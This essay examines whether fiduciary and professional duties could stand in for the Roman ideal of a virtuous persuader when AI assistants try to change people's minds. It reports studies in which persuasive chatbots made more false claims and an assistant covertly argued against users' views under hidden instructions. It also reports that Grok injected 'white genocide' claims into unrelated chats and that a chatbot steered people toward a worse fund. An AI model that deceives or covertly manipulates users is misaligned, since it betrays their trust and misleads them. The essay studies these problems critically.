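# Fiduciary and Professional Duties in Place of a Virtuous AI Persuader

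## The demand that a persuader be good, and the difficulty of applying it to an AI model

Roman writers on rhetoric held that a persuader must be a good person. This claim, the good-orator demand, goes back to Cato the Elder, a statesman of the second century BC, who defined an orator as "a good man, skilled in speaking". Quintilian, who taught rhetoric in Rome in the first century AD, opened the last book of his training manual with Cato's words. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now persuade people too, but it is unclear whose character the demand would apply to. One response is to stop asking about character and instead place enforceable duties on the companies responsible, modeled on those of trustees, doctors and lawyers.

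The response borrows from fiduciary law and professional codes. A fiduciary is someone who has undertaken to use judgment on another person's behalf and whom the law requires to put that person's interests first. A trustee who manages a family's money is the standard example. The person whose interests come first is called the beneficiary, and for an AI assistant that would usually be the user. A professional code is a licensed occupation's set of conduct rules, enforced by discipline and, at worst, loss of the licence. Both depend on accountability, meaning that someone must answer to a person or body that can demand an explanation and impose a sanction. The idea is ancient, since Athens had laws against speakers who deceived the assembly.

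The developer and the deployer of an assistant could both be answerable for it. The developer trains the model and decides what to optimise it for, and the deployer offers it to users as a product. OpenAI does both with ChatGPT, while a bank that builds a customer chatbot on another company's model is only a deployer.

### What the Romans asked for

In Cicero's *De Oratore Book 3*, the orator Lucius Crassus says that eloquence can push an audience in any direction, and that the more powerful it is, the more it needs to be combined with honesty and judgment. He says that teaching eloquence to people who lack these virtues would "give arms to madmen".

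About a century and a half later Quintilian, in *Institutio Oratoria*, went further and declared that "no man can be an orator unless he is a good man". He argued that anyone who chooses vice when he could choose virtue must be a fool, and that fools do not master difficult subjects. He added that greed, envy and the fear of exposure ruin concentration. He also thought that audiences give more weight to a good man's words, even when he says something false, and often disbelieve a bad man who is telling the truth. His remaining argument is close to a matter of definition. Of two speakers with equal talent and learning, the better man is the better orator, so a bad man can never be the perfect one.

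Critics had obvious counterexamples in Demosthenes and Cicero, the most famous speakers of Greece and Rome, whose characters many people thought poor. Quintilian defends both men, then concedes that neither was perfect and that the perfect orator may not have been born yet. Finally he supposes, for the sake of argument, that a bad man has the highest eloquence. Quintilian would still not call him an orator, just as he does not think every man who is ready with his fists is brave. The claim has then lost most of its force, because Quintilian is only refusing to use the word "orator" for a bad man who is eloquent and wins over his listeners.

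Terrill (2016), in *Reproducing Virtue*, points out that Quintilian never explicitly explains how eloquence is connected to ethics. Richard Lanham, a scholar of rhetoric, named this puzzle the "Q" question, after Quintilian. Terrill thinks the omission follows from Quintilian's teaching method. His pupils learned by imitating good models, and he expected them to absorb style and also judgment, which a teacher cannot write down as a formula.

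Quintilian also makes a weaker claim, which is the one worth keeping. In a passage on schooling, which *Quintilian, The Institutes of Oratory* reprints in English, he repeats that no one can be a true orator without being good, and then adds, "even if he could be, I would not have it so". This claim concerns who should have the skill and who deserves trust when using it, so it holds even if vice makes no one less intelligent or persuasive. Only this version matters for a machine, because a language model doesn't lose study time to distractions such as hunting, and it can change minds whether or not anyone has established that it is good.

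### Four tasks for virtue

Good character did practical work in this scheme, and the work divides into four tasks.

Restraint is the most basic, meaning that the orator must not use his skill against the people in front of him for gain. Quintilian's ideal advocate has honour "which greed cannot corrupt". In his chapter on fees, Quintilian allows a poor advocate to accept payment but condemns those who bargain like pirates and set their fees by how much danger the client is in.

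Quintilian also considers knowledge a moral matter, because an orator without "a complete knowledge of all that is just and honourable" can be neither good nor skilled. The orator should have studied nature and philosophy, but Quintilian does not want him to become a philosopher, a type he considers useless in court.

A good man will more often tell the court the truth. He must also be honest with his own client. If he comes to think the case unjust, he must say so before he drops it, and he must not deceive anyone with false hopes of success.

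The orator's last task is choosing which cases to take. Quintilian's orator will not defend everyone who asks, and in Quintilian's image, he closes the harbour of his eloquence to pirates. He prefers defence to prosecution but will prosecute when the public interest requires it. He does not choose cases to please the powerful or to make a show of opposing them. If a case he took in good faith proves unjust, he should not let embarrassment stop him from dropping it.

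In a Roman courtroom, a client hired an advocate to persuade a judge. With an AI assistant, the client and the audience are often the same person. A user who asks which pension to choose is both, so the assistant's restraint and honesty protect the same person. But when a user asks for help persuading somebody else, such as a landlord or a voter, the two roles are separate again, and acting loyally toward the user may be unfair to the listener.

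Quintilian makes a large exception to the demand for honesty. He admits, expecting his readers to be surprised, that a good man may sometimes have sound reasons to hide the truth from a judge. He notes that people lie to sick children for the children's own good, and that anyone would lie to send an assassin the wrong way. He judges such lies by their purpose. He would also allow falsehood to defend a man accused of plotting against a tyrant, or when a judge will condemn a praiseworthy act unless persuaded that it never happened. He would even have the orator work to acquit a guilty man who is going to reform. Elsewhere he writes that judges "often have to be tricked to prevent them falling into error", and that there is no disgrace in this so long as the motive is good.

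So the virtuous speaker's honesty depended on their view of what the listener ought to conclude, and the listener could not check that view. The permission depends entirely on the speaker really being good.

### How far chatbots change minds

Quintilian was writing about a handful of trained men, whereas anyone can talk to an AI persuader. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much such conversations change political opinions. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated the statements again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues. Across conditions, opinion moved an average of 9.4 points more than in a control group, and the researchers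 estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it 15.9 points more.

The most persuasive conditions were also less accurate. The researchers checked 466,769 factual claims, mostly with an AI model whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. In the average condition, 16.0% of the claims were inaccurate. In the most persuasive conditions, 29.7% were, and the models made about four times as many claims per conversation. The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The amount of information a model gave was the best predictor of how well it persuaded, and the models that gave the most information tended to get more of it wrong.

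Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later ran experiments comparing AI with skilled people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, and collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 listeners. AI shifted attitudes 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. It shifted them 5.9 points more than professional canvassers from a fundraising firm did. The AI's lead over debaters who had returned for extra coaching disappeared when the researchers held it to human typing speed and message length, which again suggests that the AI's advantage comes from the volume of text it produces. Among listeners who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

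In these conversations, the proportion of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's feeling that the persuader had "lied or made things up". This bears on Quintilian's belief that audiences see through bad men, but it does not prove him wrong about his own courts, because Roman juries often knew an advocate's reputation and these listeners were typing to strangers. It does mean that an assistant's users cannot be expected to notice when it makes false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on audiences than on the people who build and deploy the systems.

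All of this evidence comes from paid participants in conversations about politics, which differ from ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built an assistant that 3,160 Americans used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The group's opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end of the study, people whose assistant had been neutral had a single conversation in which it argued openly, and their opinions moved by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. The subject never came up for four in ten people in the covert group, and those who encountered it more often were no more persuaded.

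The result should reduce fears of secret mass propaganda, though perhaps not by as much as readers might infer from the headline number. The instructions were deliberately mild, and the researchers did not train the model to persuade. More importantly here, the limiting factor was that users seldom talked about anything relevant. That limit disappears when someone asks for advice on a matter in which the company has an interest. The experiment did not test such conversations, and a duty to the user would matter most in them.

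### Whose character?

Quintilian's demand that a persuader be good applied to one man, who took the case, chose the arguments and spoke the words. Several parties contribute to an AI assistant's argument. The people who wrote its training data supplied the facts and the mistakes, mostly without knowing it. The developer shaped the model's behaviour in post-training, which turns a text predictor into a system that converses. A deployer wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that users do not normally see. The user raised the topic and may have asked for a one-sided case.

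Experiments show that post-training and instructions can both change how accurate a persuasive model is. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that they took to be the same size and to differ only in post-training. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Instructions had an effect of similar size. When the newer version was told to argue from facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

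The developer's share and the deployer's also cannot simply be added up, because the same kind of instruction can make one model more persuasive and another less so. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than campaign advertisements. In their second experiment, a fact-heavy instruction raised the persuasive effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from about 17 percentage points to 20, but cut that of GPT-5 from 20 to 11. A deployer therefore has to know the model to predict what such an instruction will do, and the developer cannot know in advance which instructions deployers will write.

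The models in that study also took whichever side the researchers gave them. Chen and colleagues report one conversation, out of thousands, in which a model declined to persuade and set out both sides instead. Quintilian thought that a good man would hardly ever be equally willing to speak for either side. The study shows that the people giving the instructions chose the cause. But the issues were the minimum wage and college fees for illegal immigrants, and decent people argue both sides of these, so the study doesn't show that a model would argue for any cause at all.

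It is hard to treat the model itself as the bearer of character, because its behavior can change with its instructions. In the field experiment, the covert advocate and the neutral assistant ran on the same models, and Velez and colleagues turned one into the other with an undisclosed change of instructions. They mention a cruder case from May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. A developer could try to train steadier dispositions into a model, so that it refuses to mislead users whatever its instructions. That would be worth having, but users would still need some reason to believe that the developer had done it, and done it in their interest, so they would have to decide whether to trust the company.

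Examining the company's staff does not settle whether the persuader is good either, because an assistant can mislead without anyone intending it. One of the 2025 experiments used a second model to pick, from a dozen or more draft replies, the one most likely to shift the listener's opinion. Nobody rewarded false statements, yet among the open-source models the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points while persuasion rose by 2.3. Quintilian had assumed that an orator who substitutes falsehood for truth "deceives others, but not himself". His test of motive does not apply when the falsehood is a by-product of optimisation.

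### What a substitute would have to do

The main attraction of a duty here is that it can govern conduct without requiring inner goodness. It must still accomplish the four tasks. For restraint, it must stop a company from using an assistant's persuasive skill to profit at the user's expense. For knowledge, it must set a checkable standard of competence. For honesty, it must cover unintentional false claims, since a rule against lying would miss most of what the experiments found. The choice of causes is the most awkward task, because a duty owed to the user gives no obvious reason to refuse the user's bad cause or to protect the third parties whom the user wants to persuade.

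The rules must also say who is responsible for what. Otherwise the developer and deployer can each blame the other's choices, and nobody is accountable. Responsibility should fall on whoever has the power to change the outcome, and someone other than the listener must be able to notice a breach.

Quintilian could permit a speaker to mislead for a good end because he had already stipulated that the speaker was good. A company that claimed the same freedom for its AI model would be asking users to trust a motive they cannot inspect, in a product that talks to millions of people. The reason for turning to duties was to avoid relying on that kind of trust, so rules for AI assistants will probably have to be stricter about honesty than Quintilian was.

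## How fiduciary law restrains a self-interested adviser, and how well it works

Quintilian trusted a good man to decide when misleading a judge was justified, but courts in England and America are more suspicious of trustees, lawyers and other fiduciaries. They assume that anyone with a personal stake in a decision may be swayed by it, however decent the person is, and they try to remove the stake, mainly through the duty of loyalty. Under this duty, a fiduciary may not, without authorisation, act under a conflict of interest or profit from the position. Most of the evidence on whether the duty works comes from financial advice, where sales and disciplinary records provide data.

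### Becoming a fiduciary

The duty begins with an undertaking, an express or implied promise to act for someone else. Nobody has to sign a contract or use the word "fiduciary". A lawyer gives the undertaking by taking on a client, and a trustee by accepting the trust. A car dealer gives no such undertaking, because the buyer knows the dealer is there to make a sale. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court held that a dealer normally gives none even when it also arranges the buyer's loan and takes a commission from the lender.

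The promise becomes risky for the client when the adviser has discretion. A broker told to buy 100 shares of a named company at today's price has little to decide, and so little room to be disloyal. But if the client says "invest this for my retirement", the broker chooses the investments, and the client usually can't tell a good choice from one that merely suits the broker.

In the United States, people who call themselves financial advisers have long owed their clients different duties. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) explains that investment advisers owe clients a fiduciary duty, whereas brokers traditionally had only to recommend something suitable. A suitable product had to fit the customer's needs, but if several did, the broker could recommend the one with the highest commission. Since 2020 a federal rule has required brokers to act in the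 "best interest" of ordinary customers, although the regulator chose not to make them full fiduciaries. About 84% of the investment advisers registered with that regulator were also registered as brokers, so the same person could switch between the two roles from one conversation to the next.

Facciolo (2015) rightly criticizes the American debate for becoming an argument about who deserves the fiduciary label instead of examining particular practices and the conflicts they create. Justice Felix Frankfurter made a similar point in 1943, when he wrote that calling a man a fiduciary only begins the analysis. A court still has to ask whom he owes a duty to, what the duty requires and what follows if he breaks it.

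### The rules against conflict and profit

The classic case is *Keech v Sandford*, which Lord Chancellor King decided in 1726. A trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the lease was about to run out, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child, and the landlord refused. The trustee then took a new lease for himself. King made him hand over the lease and his profits from it to the child.

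The result looks harsh, because the child could not have had the lease anyway and King did not find that the trustee had cheated. King admitted that the trustee was the only person who could not take the lease. But he thought that if trustees could keep leases that landlords refused to renew for beneficiaries, few would ever be renewed for beneficiaries. A trustee who gains from the landlord's refusal has no reason to argue against it, and nobody else sees how hard he tried.

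Lawyers usually split the duty of loyalty into two rules. The conflict rule forbids a fiduciary from acting where their own interest might conflict with the client's. The profit rule forbids them from keeping a gain they made through their position. An adviser who takes a secret commission breaks both rules.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, discussed the basis for these rules in *Bray v Ford* (1896), a libel case. Ford, a solicitor and a governor of Yorkshire College in Leeds, had charged the college for legal work, and he sued Bray, another governor, for attacking him over it in a letter. Lord Herschell said that a person in Ford's position may not make a profit unless someone has expressly provided for it. He based this rule on the danger that, "human nature being what it is", interest will sway a fiduciary more than duty, and not on morality. He added that people could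 often depart from it without doing anything immoral or feeling that they had done wrong.

Salmon, the defendant in *Meinhard v Salmon* (1928), had leased a Manhattan hotel for 20 years. Meinhard put up half the money to convert it, and Salmon managed it. Shortly before the lease ended, the landowner offered Salmon a much bigger project on the site and the plots around it, and Salmon accepted without telling Meinhard. New York's highest court ruled by four votes to three that Meinhard was entitled to a share. Its chief judge, Benjamin Cardozo, wrote that a trustee must meet "something stricter than the morals of the market place", and that honesty alone was not enough.

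Cardozo faulted Salmon for keeping quiet, which deprived Meinhard of any chance to compete for the new lease. He accepted that Salmon had very likely acted in good faith, believing he was free to ignore his partner once their venture was nearly over. Herschell would have reached the same result without Cardozo's talk of honour, which sounds like a demand for a virtuous person. Legal scholars still argue about whether real loyalty requires the right motive as well as the right conduct, but neither judge made the outcome depend on motive.

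### Why good intentions are no defence

A court cannot reliably find out what an adviser was thinking, and the adviser may not know either. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that a conflict of interest usually biases advisers' judgment rather than tempting them to cheat. Few advisers knowingly recommend a worse option for the money. More often, the right answer is unclear, and the option that pays the adviser more looks good even when the adviser is sincerely trying to find what is best for the client. If courts excused every adviser who meant well, they would excuse most of those whose pay had biased their advice.

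The strict rule applies even to people who have done no harm. In *Boardman v Phipps* (House of Lords, 1966), a trust's solicitor used information he had gained while acting for the trust to buy shares in a company the trust partly owned. He reorganised the company, and both he and the trust made a lot of money. Everyone agreed that he was honest, but the judges voted three to two to make him give up his profit. They allowed him generous pay for his work. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court again refused to soften the rule, for fiduciaries who said they would have made the same profit even if they had behaved properly.

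John Langbein, a trust-law scholar at Yale, argued in 2005 that a trustee should be allowed to defend a conflicted deal by proving that it served the beneficiary's best interest. Otherwise, he pointed out, trustees will avoid some deals that would have been good for everyone. The proposal seems reasonable for a family trust with complete records and enough money at stake to pay for a long trial. It suits advice to the general public much less well, because a client with modest savings would have to fight an expert over whether the expert's advice was good, which the client couldn't judge in the first place.

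### Consent, and who has to prove it

The law allows some conflicts of interest if the people affected consent with full knowledge of the facts. An adviser may then take a commission, and a lawyer may sometimes act for two clients whose interests differ. A small-print statement that the firm "may receive payments from third parties" is usually not enough. The adviser should tell the client who is making the payment, how much it is, and that a similar product pays no commission, if one exists. American courts often also consider whether the deal was fair.

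The burden of proof makes this requirement much stronger. In most lawsuits the plaintiff has to prove every part of the claim. Here the client has to prove only that the adviser was a fiduciary and had a conflict or made a profit. The adviser must then prove that the client knew the facts and agreed. This is sensible, since the adviser controls the records and the client may not have known there was anything to ask about. An adviser who wants to keep a commission therefore needs evidence of consent recorded at the time, because a vague memory of having mentioned it will probably not be enough.

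### What the client gets back

Suppose a client gives an adviser $100,000 to invest for 20 years. Two funds hold similar investments. One returns 6% a year after fees and pays advisers nothing. The other returns 5% because its fees are higher, and its managers pay the adviser $5,000 for each sale of this size. The adviser recommends the 5% fund and doesn't mention the payment.

After 20 years the client has $100,000 × 1.05²⁰, or about $265,300. In the 6% fund it would have been $100,000 × 1.06²⁰, or about $320,700. The difference is about $55,400, roughly eleven times what the adviser earned.

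The client can ask for disgorgement or compensation. Disgorgement is an order that the adviser hand over the profit from the breach, here the $5,000 plus interest, or about $13,300 in total if the court used a compound rate of 5%. The client does not have to show any loss to get it. To get compensation for the $55,400, the client must connect the loss to the breach, typically by showing that honest advice would have led to the 6% fund. Courts differ on how much of that the client has to prove. They will not normally award both sums in full, because the fund's managers paid the commission out of the client's fees and the client would recover some of the money twice, so a client who can prove the loss will choose compensation.

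Now suppose that the recommended fund unexpectedly returns 7%. The client ends up with $387,000, about $66,000 more than the other fund would have produced, and has no loss to claim for. The adviser must still give up the $5,000. The good result was luck and doesn't show that the adviser was loyal, because the payment already gave the adviser a reason to favor the fund when recommending it. If advisers could keep commissions whenever a fund did well, they would have a reason to accept every commission offered and hope the funds did well.

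Disgorgement is still a fairly weak deterrent when clients seldom find out, because an adviser who gets caught gives up only the improper gain. If only a quarter of conflicted sales come to light, the adviser earns an average of $3,750 on each one, ignoring interest and legal costs. Compensation deters more. If the adviser would owe $55,400, the sale stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught passes 9%, or about 24% if the payment is due in 20 years and the adviser discounts it at 5% a year.

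The loyalty rules would not help the client if the adviser had received no commission and had simply picked a poor fund. The client would then need to rely on the duty of care and show that a competent adviser would have done better. Australian courts treat fiduciary duties purely as prohibitions and leave competence to other areas of law, while Canadian courts also use them to require positive action. Under either approach, the loyalty rules restrain the adviser, but a separate standard is needed to require the knowledge expected of the old orator.

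### Whether the duty changes advice

The best evidence comes from annuities, which are insurance contracts that people buy for retirement income. They are complicated, and the person selling them often earns a commission.

*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) estimates the duty's effect by comparing US states. Courts in some states hold brokers to a fiduciary duty under the common law, which judges develop case by case, and courts in other states do not. Using records of individual sales of deferred annuities, which start to pay out years after the purchase, the paper finds that the duty raised investors' risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points a year. In the example above, going from 5% to 5.25% would give the client about $13,000 more after 20 years. That closes a little less than a quarter of the gap between the two funds,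 so the duty makes a real difference but still leaves plenty of room for bad advice.

The duty also reduced market entry among affected firms by 16%, probably for two reasons. It creates fixed costs, such as compliance staff and paperwork, which a firm has to pay however good its advice is, and it makes bad advice more expensive to give. If the duty only added fixed costs, it might improve average returns just by changing which firms survive. Bhattacharya and colleagues built a model of the market to separate the two effects and concluded that both were present. In their simulations, advice kept improving as the duty became stricter. This result favors a strict rule, but the simulations go beyond anything the states have tried, and better advice doesn't help savers who can no longer find an adviser.

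*Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) studied variable annuities, whose value depends on the investments inside them. Insurers typically pay brokers more for selling the expensive ones, and the paper found that sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. In 2016 the US Department of Labor put forward a rule that would have held brokers to a fiduciary standard. Sales of high-expense annuities then fell by 52%.

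A comparison over time rules out other causes less well than a comparison between states. Still, the fall was large, and it followed a rule that hardly had time to operate before a federal appeals court struck it down in 2018. Brokers presumably did not become more virtuous in 2016, but the prospect of liability changed what was worth selling, which is how Herschell would have expected the rule to work.

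### Advisers who break the rules and come back

The annuity studies measure ordinary advice, most of it legal. The results for outright misconduct are much worse. Egan and colleagues examined the records of about 1.2 million people registered as financial advisers in the United States between 2005 and 2015. They counted only fairly clear cases, such as regulatory and criminal offences and disputes that ended in the customer's favour. About 7% of advisers had such a record, and the median payment to a customer was $40,000.

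Roughly a third of advisers with a misconduct record had offended more than once. An adviser with a record was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those were working in the industry again within a year. They tended to move to firms that already employed more people with records. At some firms more than one adviser in seven had a record, compared with about one in 36 at one of the firms with the lowest rates.

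A rough calculation in the study suggests why employers are so forgiving. Advisers with recent misconduct were 10 percentage points more likely to offend in the following year, and the average settlement was $550,000, so firing one saved an expected $55,000 in settlements. But the advisers whom firms kept brought in about $52,000 a year more than the ones they fired. These figures are close enough that a firm interested only in money could reasonably choose either to keep or to fire an adviser. Disciplining the individual does little if the employer gains from ignoring misconduct, which is one reason to place duties on companies as well as on the people who speak for them.

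There is no sign in these records that advisers who owed a fiduciary duty behaved better. About 22% of those registered both as brokers and as investment advisers had a disclosure on file, compared with 11% of those who were only brokers and 12% of those who were only investment advisers. Disclosures include unproven complaints and personal bankruptcies. But on the narrower measure, too, brokers who were also investment advisers were more likely than other brokers to be reprimanded for misconduct, and firms punished them less for it.

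These advisers may have had different clients or more supervision, and a stricter standard gives clients more to complain about. The data also include only misconduct that somebody detected, so they don't establish that the duty made advisers worse. Egan and colleagues sensibly suggest that a fiduciary standard can improve investment results without being enough to deal with misconduct. A rule about commissions can change what a typical adviser recommends, but it has much less effect on someone who forges a signature and expects to find another job.

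All of these records were public, so customers could have avoided a good deal of harm by looking up their advisers, but evidently many did not. Misconduct was more common in places with older and less educated populations, even when the researchers counted only cases brought by a firm or a regulator. So publishing information does not protect people who never see it or don't know how to use it.

### Whether it helps to tell the client

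Disclosure is the cheapest way for an adviser to handle a conflict of interest, because the adviser can keep taking the money. It is also necessary under fiduciary law for a client's consent to be valid. But several experiments suggest that disclosure on its own can make advice worse.

The best-known experiment is reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), with details in Cain's doctoral thesis of the same name. In it, 147 students played either an adviser or a client. Advisers examined a jar of coins closely and suggested what it was worth. Clients saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read the suggestion and guessed the jar's value, earning more the closer they came. Some advisers also earned more when the client's guess was accurate. Others earned more when the guess was too high, and some of their clients saw a note in large bold type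 explaining how the adviser was paid. There were six jars, worth $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Client's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
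| Client's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Once clients had received the warning, advisers exaggerated about twice as much. Clients seemed to trust the advice less, but they discounted it by only about $2.50 more, while the advice had gone up by $4. Their average guess under disclosure happened to be almost exactly right, but individual guesses were more scattered, so the typical client was further off and earned less. The drop in earnings is the weakest part of the result because it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

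The students also knew little about the jars, and nearly everyone guessed too low, so an inflated suggestion could accidentally bring a client closer to the truth. A second experiment, with 261 people, used the sale prices of real houses near the university, and each client kept the same adviser for four rounds. The houses had sold for an average of about $190,000. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand $255,000. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, give two explanations for why disclosure led to higher suggestions. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the client to discount the advice, or they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

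Sunita Sah repeated the house-price experiment in 2019 and again found that disclosure made the advice more biased. Like the original researchers, she found little or no effect on the clients' guesses. But when she pooled the two experiments, clients were financially worse off with disclosure. The effect on advisers therefore seems reliable, at least for volunteers playing a role, but the harm to clients is less certain.

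Disclosure can also put pressure on the client. In six experiments reported in *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people could trust advice less after a disclosure and still feel more pressure to follow it. Some felt obliged to help the adviser once they knew what the adviser stood to gain, and rejecting the advice could look like an accusation.

Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when clients get feedback and advisers have reputations to protect, or when clients can punish bad advice. Cain and Banker reply that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. In one of them, a client who imposed a sanction could be sure that it would hit an adviser who had given bad advice. Real clients seldom know whether a poor result came from bias or bad luck. Cain is defending his own earlier work here, but the objection is good. Reputation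 does not always make disclosure work either. When Deck and Tracy let advisers compete for clients in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, they found little self-serving bias until they introduced disclosure.

Professionals may react differently from students. In an interview published by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Sah said that practising doctors and financial advisers gave better advice when they had to disclose conflicts of interest. In her view, disclosure reminds people of the norms of their setting, so it helps where the norm is to put clients first and does harm where everyone expects self-interest.

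The coin-jar experiments tested disclosure in place of a fiduciary duty, so they leave room for fiduciary law to work better. The students who played advisers owed their clients no loyalty, and the rules let them exaggerate. Their clients could not refuse the conflict or go to another adviser. A fiduciary, by contrast, must give up the profit unless the client agrees to it. Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* found that disclosure worked better when advisers could avoid the conflict altogether. An adviser who would have to admit to a commission can decide not to take it. Sah's later review, *The paradox of disclosure* (2023), argues for policies that resolve conflicts instead of merely revealing them.

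In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Human advisers with a financial incentive had a significantly smaller effect. The chatbot was just as persuasive when it was presented as a bank's own and the bank's interest was disclosed. A bank could therefore disclose its interest and still sell the worse fund, so a duty of loyalty would have to cover what the bank earns from the recommendation.

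## Information fiduciaries: the proposal for technology companies and the case against it

Unlike banks that give investment advice, search engines and social networks have mostly not had to deal with fiduciary law, because they never undertook to act on anyone's behalf. In 2014 Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed that some of them should owe fiduciary duties anyway because of what they know about their users, and he called such companies information fiduciaries. He was thinking of Facebook and Google rather than AI assistants. Legal scholars argued over the proposal for years, and most of their objections are also relevant to AI companies.

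### Balkin's argument

Balkin (2014), in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, started from the law of malpractice. A lawyer, doctor or accountant who learns a client's secrets must use them for the client's benefit, and may not reveal them or use them against the client. Online companies hold similar secrets about millions of people, but their legal position is closer to that of a stranger who heard the secrets and owes the client nothing. They owe users little beyond what their terms of service promise, and they write those terms themselves and can change them.

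In a 2018 essay, *Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain*, Balkin calls the deal unfair to users, even though they could in theory refuse it. The company can watch its users in detail, but they can't see how it works. They also can't tell what their information is worth, because details that look harmless alone, such as location or typing speed, can reveal a great deal when combined. Data about one person also helps the company guess things about friends and strangers who agreed to nothing. Users therefore have to trust the company, much as patients have to trust a doctor whose work they can't check. Courts have for centuries placed fiduciary duties on people who hold such power over others, and Balkin argues that a company that creates the same dependence should owe these duties too, whatever its size.

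Balkin proposes duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. Under the first two, a company must keep personal data secure and share it only with firms that accept the same duties. The duty of loyalty forbids the company from gaining at its users' expense and requires it to avoid conflicts of interest that would tempt it to do so. In particular, it may not manipulate users. Balkin defines manipulation narrowly, as influence that preys on a person's emotional weaknesses and lack of knowledge, benefits the manipulator or its allies, and leaves the person worse off.

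His main example is the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018. A data scientist working for a political consultancy used a personality quiz to collect data from about 300,000 Facebook users and, through them, from an estimated 87 million people. The consultancy used the data to build psychological profiles and aim advertisements at people who knew nothing about it. Balkin thinks Facebook failed in all three duties because it did not vet its partners properly or bind them to protect the data, let others manipulate its users for profit, and did too little to get the data back.

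These duties are less demanding than a doctor's. Balkin accepts that a platform may offer a free service in return for personal data and use the data to target advertisements, although he admits that this creates "a perpetual conflict of interest". Under the rule in *Keech v Sandford*, a court would take away the advertising profits unless users had given informed consent, but Balkin would only forbid platforms to earn them through manipulation or bad faith. In 2014 he also suggested that platforms might owe less candour than professionals do, because platforms depend on trade secrets. His proposal is stricter than ordinary fiduciary law on consent, however. A lawyer's client can agree to many conflicts of interest, but Balkin's duties would apply regardless of a company's privacy policy.

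The duty of care is also narrower than its name suggests, since it mostly concerns how a company handles data. Balkin wants to leave platforms largely free to decide what people see. A chatbot that protected its users' data but mistakenly gave them false information about pensions would probably break none of the three duties, so the proposal does little to ensure that a chatbot has the knowledge Quintilian expected of an orator.

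### From theory to a bill in Congress

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, added a reason for companies to agree. Balkin (2016) summarises their joint plan in *A Grand Bargain to Protect Digital Privacy*. Companies could volunteer to become information fiduciaries, and in return federal law would shield them from a wide range of state and local rules. Balkin and Zittrain modelled the plan on a 1998 copyright law that protects websites from some lawsuits if they follow a set procedure. Companies that declined would stay subject to state and local rules.

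*How to Exercise the Power You Didn't Ask For* (2018), Zittrain's essay for Harvard Business Review, gives examples of what the duty would prohibit. If the navigation app Waze recommended a "best route" past a Burger King because it earns a commission when the driver stops to eat, it would be putting its own interests ahead of the driver's. Companies could still advertise dog food to dog owners, but they could not push payday loans at people whose data marks them as financially and emotionally vulnerable. Zittrain also worried that sponsors could pay to be the answer given by voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, which offer one answer where a search engine offers a page of links. The same worry applies to today's chatbots, which fit that description better than Alexa did.

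This kind of loyalty does not guarantee accuracy. Zittrain thought that platforms should give accurate information to the many users who want it, and colourful, opinionated material, perhaps labelled, to those who prefer that. He saw this as an advantage because nobody would have to decide for society which content is good. But an assistant that followed this principle could be completely loyal to a user who enjoys agreement and still leave that user badly misinformed.

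Richards and Hartzog (2022), in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, argue that existing privacy law fails to stop companies from exploiting the people who trust them. They propose a duty of loyalty that borrows from fiduciary law without copying Balkin's model. It would cover the design of products as well as the use of data, and users could not waive it. Covering design matters for AI assistants because an assistant can steer someone toward a sponsor's product in a single conversation without using any stored personal data.

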